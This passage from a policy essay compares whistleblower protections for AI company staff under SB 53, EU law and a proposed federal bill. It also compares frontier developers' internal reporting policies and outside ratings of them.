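Ruth may also report a breach of SB 53 itself. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and no developer may make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If Ruth's company promised in its framework to run a certain test before every launch and then skipped it, she can report that without estimating casualties. Because the law makes these promises binding, employees can report some dangers that would otherwise break no law. A company can, however, limit its legal exposure by promising less.

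A covered employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, anyone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the reported problem. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. Developers may not adopt or enforce any policy or contract that prevents these reports, or retaliate against someone who makes them.

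The word "prevents" in SB 53 could cause disputes. The SEC has applied its own rule against impeding reports even to waivers of whistleblower awards, but an AI developer could argue that such a waiver does not prevent anyone from reporting. SB 53 has no rule on arbitration, so if Ruth had signed an arbitration clause, her retaliation claim would probably go to an arbitrator. She could still ask a court for a temporary order in the meantime, and the judge would have to consider the chilling effect on her colleagues.

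### The channel SB 53 requires

Large developers must run an internal process that lets covered employees report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that a report does not go to anyone accused in it.

These duties address the belief that reporting is futile, which Francis found to be one of the two main reasons NHS staff stayed silent. Under SB 53, Ruth would get an update each month, and her manager couldn't stop the directors from learning about her report. If the directors don't know about the danger, this should raise p, the chance in the earlier inequality that the report changes anything. It does little if they know and want to launch anyway.

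Anyone covered can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she also has "reasonable cause" for that belief. An inexperienced tester who is sincerely alarmed by a result she has misread could therefore report it anonymously, but she might have no protection if the company identified her.

Enforcement depends largely on employees who are willing to sue. The law sets penalties of up to $1 million for failures such as not publishing a framework, but not for running a reporting channel badly. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees, and the burden of proof favours her as it does under section 1102.5. Another recent California law, SB 497, creates a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues explain in *The AI Whistleblower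 Protection Act* (2026).

The timing of a dismissal matters because the employer's motive is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under a presumption of retaliation, OpenAI would have to prove its account, but only if her objections counted as a protected report.

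Developers must also tell covered employees about these rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticises the law in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* but welcomes its recognition that employees need reminding of their rights. A notice could matter a good deal because people tend to assume that any terms they have signed are enforceable.

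From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish a yearly summary of the reports received from covered employees. This will be a count of external reports. The company's directors will see the internal reports, but the law doesn't require the company to publish how many there were.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets safety and transparency duties for large developers but has no whistleblower section. Staff in New York have to rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of legal violations and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Unlike in California, where employees can choose whether to report internally or to a public body, an employee in New York must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her employer first.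 There are exceptions, including for imminent danger.

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, since 2 August 2026. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff may also report directly to an authority. No contract can waive these rights, even through an arbitration clause signed before the dispute.

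The Directive protects a much wider group than SB 53 does. The European appendix to OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help someone else to report. According to the appendix, European law may also protect a disclosure to the media if the employee has already reported the problem without getting appropriate action in time, reasonably sees an imminent danger to the public, or expects a report to the authorities to lead to retaliation or destroyed evidence. This protection for media disclosures is close to what *A Right to Warn* asked for in 2024.

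The Directive protects only reports about breaches of the law, so in principle, like most American statutes, it leaves out reports about dangers that break no law. In practice this gap may be small, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored strong evidence that its model had a dangerous ability could be breaking that rule.

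The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online tool for external reports in November 2025. People can use it and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Ruth could send a report from California, but European law would probably give her little protection if her American employer then dismissed her. The Directive also does not protect Google DeepMind's staff in London, who have to rely on British law.

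### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The House version is H.R. 3460. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

A security vulnerability is any lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A warning that a foreign spy could copy the company's model weights would count as a report of one, as would a memo like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he sent to OpenAI's board. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so a warning about the poisoner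 could count.

The bill would fully protect internal reports. Ruth could go to her supervisor, or to anyone at the company she reasonably believed could investigate or deal with the problem, without also contacting an agency. The bill therefore avoids the result in *Digital Realty*, but it would not require companies to set up a reporting channel.

An employee who faced retaliation would complain to the Labor Department, and could take the case to a federal court and a jury if the department hadn't decided it within 180 days. She could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. No contract could waive these rights, including through an arbitration clause. This protection would be effective, unlike California's own ban on forced arbitration, which failed.

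| | SB 53 | EU Directive and AI Act | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who handle critical safety risks | Anyone who learned of the breach through work | Current and former employees and contractors |
| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones | No, but ignoring a systemic risk may be a breach | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
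| Internal reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Duty to run an internal channel | Large developers, with anonymity | Companies with 50 or more workers | None |
| Contract terms | Ban on terms that prevent a protected report | No waiver of rights | No waiver of rights |
| Forced arbitration of retaliation claims | No rule | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Public disclosure | No | In limited circumstances | No |

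### What critics want to change in the bill

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about a failure to respond appropriately. That wording would require an employee to show both that a danger existed and that the company had handled it badly. They point out that no comparable federal statute requires both, and that an employer could cite almost any response, however superficial, in its defense.

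This wording could cause particular trouble for internal reports. When Ruth first tells her manager about a dangerous result, the company may not have had a chance to respond, so she may have no failure to report yet. Read literally, the bill might protect only her second warning. A court might well read it more generously, and the bill would protect her if she reasonably believed the company had already failed to respond properly. But if lawmakers want managers to hear about dangers early, it would be safer to use the simpler wording that Gitau and colleagues propose, which protects any report of a substantial and specific danger.

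They also want the bill to ban terms that discourage reporting, as the SEC's rule does. Under the current text, Ruth's employer couldn't enforce an NDA against her over a protected report, but it could still leave a frightening NDA in her contract. This is a serious omission because people often obey clauses that no court would enforce.

The bill's remedy may also be too small for people who earn much of their pay in equity. Suppose Ruth earns $560,000 a year, half of it in equity, and is unlawfully dismissed and out of work for a year. Double back pay would be $560,000 if a court counted only her salary and $1.12 million if it counted the equity too. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law on unvested equity as unsettled and want the bill to include equity explicitly.

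The bill would leave some people unprotected. Evaluators who test a developer's models often work for a separate organisation and are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Gitau and colleagues compare this with the early years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, when the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later extended the law to subsidiaries. Employees on work visas may also have to leave the country if they are dismissed, and the bill does not address immigration status.

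Luskin adds in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the federal bill should cover breaches of a company's own safety procedures. SB 53 already covers breaches of published frameworks. The federal bill covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so a breach of SB 53 would count as an AI violation only if it also involved a substantial danger. Luskin notes that the bill offers no financial awards.

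According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. This argument has some merit for reports to outside bodies, which could leak, but very little for internal reports, because the information stays in the company. The companies' positions have varied from bill to bill, and Anthropic, for example, openly supported SB 53.

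Congress had not passed the bill by late August 2026. The Senate had sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. In June, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

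### What a stock market listing changes

Anthropic has filed to list its shares. Once it was listed, Sarbanes-Oxley would cover its employees' internal reports about securities fraud, even if Congress passed no new law. A listed company also makes many more statements to investors, including about risk. If Ruth's employer told shareholders that it tested every model thoroughly and she knew that it didn't, her safety concern could also be a concern about misleading investors. The law would still not cover a report about a danger that the company had described honestly.

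Listed companies must also have an audit committee of independent directors, with a procedure for employees to complain anonymously about accounting. This gives staff a route to the board, although accounting has little to do with dangerous model abilities.

Once the company is listed and Ruth can sell her vested shares on an exchange, it can no longer use access to tender offers as leverage, although it may stop staff from selling for the first few months. But listed shares have a public price, which can fall the day a newspaper reports a problem, so she and her colleagues would see how much a public warning had cost them. If she knew about a serious danger before investors did, she might not be allowed to sell until it became public.

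### OpenAI's policy before and after its revision

In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its policy on raising concerns. It published a longer version in January 2026. The differences between the two versions matter most for someone who objects to a decision rather than to misconduct.

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), staff could report AI safety problems that broke a law, regulation or company policy. Concerns about business decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the teams responsible for those decisions. An employee who thought a launch was too dangerous would probably have had to raise the concern with the people who wanted to launch.

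The 2026 version of OpenAI's reporting policy creates a separate category for AI safety concerns, including weak safeguards, gaps in testing before a launch and emerging risks from new abilities. OpenAI encourages staff to raise these concerns in ordinary discussions first, but staff can escalate them at any time to the Compliance team or through an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. Compliance consults experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

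This is a real improvement, but the review has a limited purpose. Compliance checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and OpenAI states that the review isn't a formal investigation. If the decision-makers have read Ruth's results and disagree with her, Compliance can close the matter. She has no stated right to appeal or to take the matter to the board committee herself.

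OpenAI's policy protects people who reasonably believe their concern, even if it turns out to be wrong, and excludes only concerns they know to be false or misleading. Its broad definition of retaliation includes isolating someone but excludes "honest feedback or performance management", so staff and the company could disagree about whether a poor review counts. The 2024 version also forbade staff to try to identify an anonymous reporter. In the main text of the new version, OpenAI replaced that ban with an assurance that the company can't use the hotline's metadata to identify reporters.

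OpenAI's policy allows staff to contact regulators, law enforcement or Congress without telling the company, and mentions the California attorney general's hotline for catastrophic safety issues. Outside the EU, this permission doesn't extend to the press. OpenAI (2026) says its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

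The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 version, although OpenAI said it was already revising it. AIWI judged in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) that the new version fully or partly addressed 8 of the group's 13 recommendations, and called the policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer.

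AIWI also compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 and found no commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or a separate route for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of this without putting it in the policy. AIWI welcomed OpenAI's new aims of acknowledging a report within two business days and giving an update within 30 days. But these deadlines appear in the section on misconduct. In the section on AI safety concerns, OpenAI promises only that Compliance will tell the person who raised the concern when its review is over.

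### What the other developers disclose

Anthropic has published one of its reporting policies, which covers suspected breaches of the company's risk framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, research partners and evaluation organisations also seem able to use it, and anonymous reports go through a NAVEX tool. A broader policy on breaches of law and company rules remains internal. In October 2024 Anthropic committed to letting staff take a report to the board if it concerned the officer who runs the process.

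In February 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This could help people with a vague worry, who are probably the easiest to deter. But the published channel covers only breaches of the company's framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.0 weakened an earlier commitment to pause development, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by July. An employee can't report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn, although she might still raise the danger under the internal policy.

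For the remaining developers, outsiders have little more than survey answers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes a questionnaire with 16 questions on whistleblowing. Google DeepMind answered in mid-2026 that nothing had changed since its previous response, and xAI didn't take part, so the table uses both companies' answers from the winter 2025 edition.

| | What is public | Whom the policy protects | Anonymous reports | Who receives reports |
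|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The full policy | Current staff and contractors; former staff where EU law requires it | Yes, with technical protection | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal or the hotline; Compliance may involve the board |
| Anthropic | The policy on breaches of its scaling framework | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Yes, with technical protection | The officer who runs the process, or the board if the report concerns that officer |
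| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Yes, with technical protection | Several options, including a board member or committee |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct | Current and former staff, contractors, research partners | Yes, under a protocol still in development in mid-2026 | The AI governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk |
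| xAI | Only that a policy exists | No answer | Yes, with no technical protection specified | Managers, HR or Legal |

All five companies say they protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause. xAI's policy looks the weakest. xAI says it covers only violations of law, sets no deadlines for a response and doesn't list any specific form of retaliation as forbidden. The policy apparently wouldn't cover a warning that a lawful model was dangerous, unless SB 53 protected the person who gave it.

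The companies also answered a question about contract terms that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns. OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they had clauses that limited public disclosure but explicitly exempted internal reports and reports to regulators. Google DeepMind's answer fits what later became known about its lifetime clause. Anthropic said its agreements contained no such restrictions. It must have some confidentiality terms, so it presumably meant that it doesn't expect them to deter anyone.

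### How far to trust the ratings

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June for its summer 2026 assessment. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas. In governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators in this area concern whistleblowing, but the fourth covers company structure and the experts chose their own weights, so the grades don't measure reporting policy alone.

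The institute considered the quality of Meta's policy reasonable, but thought the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. This seems fair, because employees who watched Meta pursue Sarah Wynn-Williams have better evidence of the company's attitude to critics than a code of conduct can give them, even though her case concerned public disclosure and not an internal report.

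The survey answers need careful reading because companies chose them from a list. OpenAI said that it protected external disclosure "under all listed conditions", in reply to a question that gave journalists and civil-society groups as examples. However, its attached note and the main text of its policy mention only government agencies. OpenAI also told the institute that staff could report to a board member or committee, but the contacts named in the policy don't include the board. The answers may reflect OpenAI's practice, or the questionnaire may have had no suitable option. The differences between the answers and the policy can be seen only because OpenAI published the policy in full.

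AIWI's *AI Companies* rates companies only on what they have made public. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including its scope, procedures and protections. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and what the people who made reports thought of the process.

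Of the six companies AIWI rates, only OpenAI reaches Level 1 and none reaches Level 2. Anthropic remains at Level 0 in the table, perhaps because its published policy covers only one kind of breach or because the table is out of date. Google DeepMind called its policy public in the institute's survey, but AIWI disagrees because outsiders can read the code of conduct but not the internal policies behind it.

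A company could reach Level 2 and still treat employees who report concerns badly, as AIWI acknowledges. But an employee estimating p and c, the expected cost of retaliation, most needs to know outcomes, and publishing them would not be unusual. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, cited by AIWI, found that 54 percent published statistics on whistleblowing cases. NHS guardians even publish how many people say they suffered for speaking up. If a developer worries that a small number of cases would identify someone, it could combine several quarters or report ranges.

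### Whether staff know the channels and trust them

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many didn't know about their company's internal reporting system or didn't understand it. In its anonymous survey, one person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers were automatically told when someone took training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage the people most likely to need it.

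These accounts are almost the only evidence about internal reporting at AI developers. But AIWI gives no sample size, response rate or percentages, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their policies when it presented the accounts. People with a grievance were probably more willing to talk. The interviews show that ignorance and distrust exist among AI staff, but not how common they are.

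One company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Karl Koch, AIWI's founder and a co-author of several of the analyses of AI whistleblower law, told Transformer about the letter but declined to name the company. Any employees who heard about the letter could reasonably have wondered how the company would respond to criticism from one of them.

AIWI advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, even internally. It cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This doesn't show that reporting internally is riskier than reporting externally. If 95 percent of all reports were internal, people who reported internally would account for about 95 percent of retaliation cases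 even if both kinds of report carried the same risk.

A better reason for the advice is that company lawyers have to act in the company's interest, not the reporter's. But an employee who must find a lawyer before mentioning a strange test result may decide not to mention it, and then a manager who could have fixed the problem in an afternoon won't learn about it. If staff understood and trusted the reporting policy, they could consult a lawyer only if the first conversation went badly.
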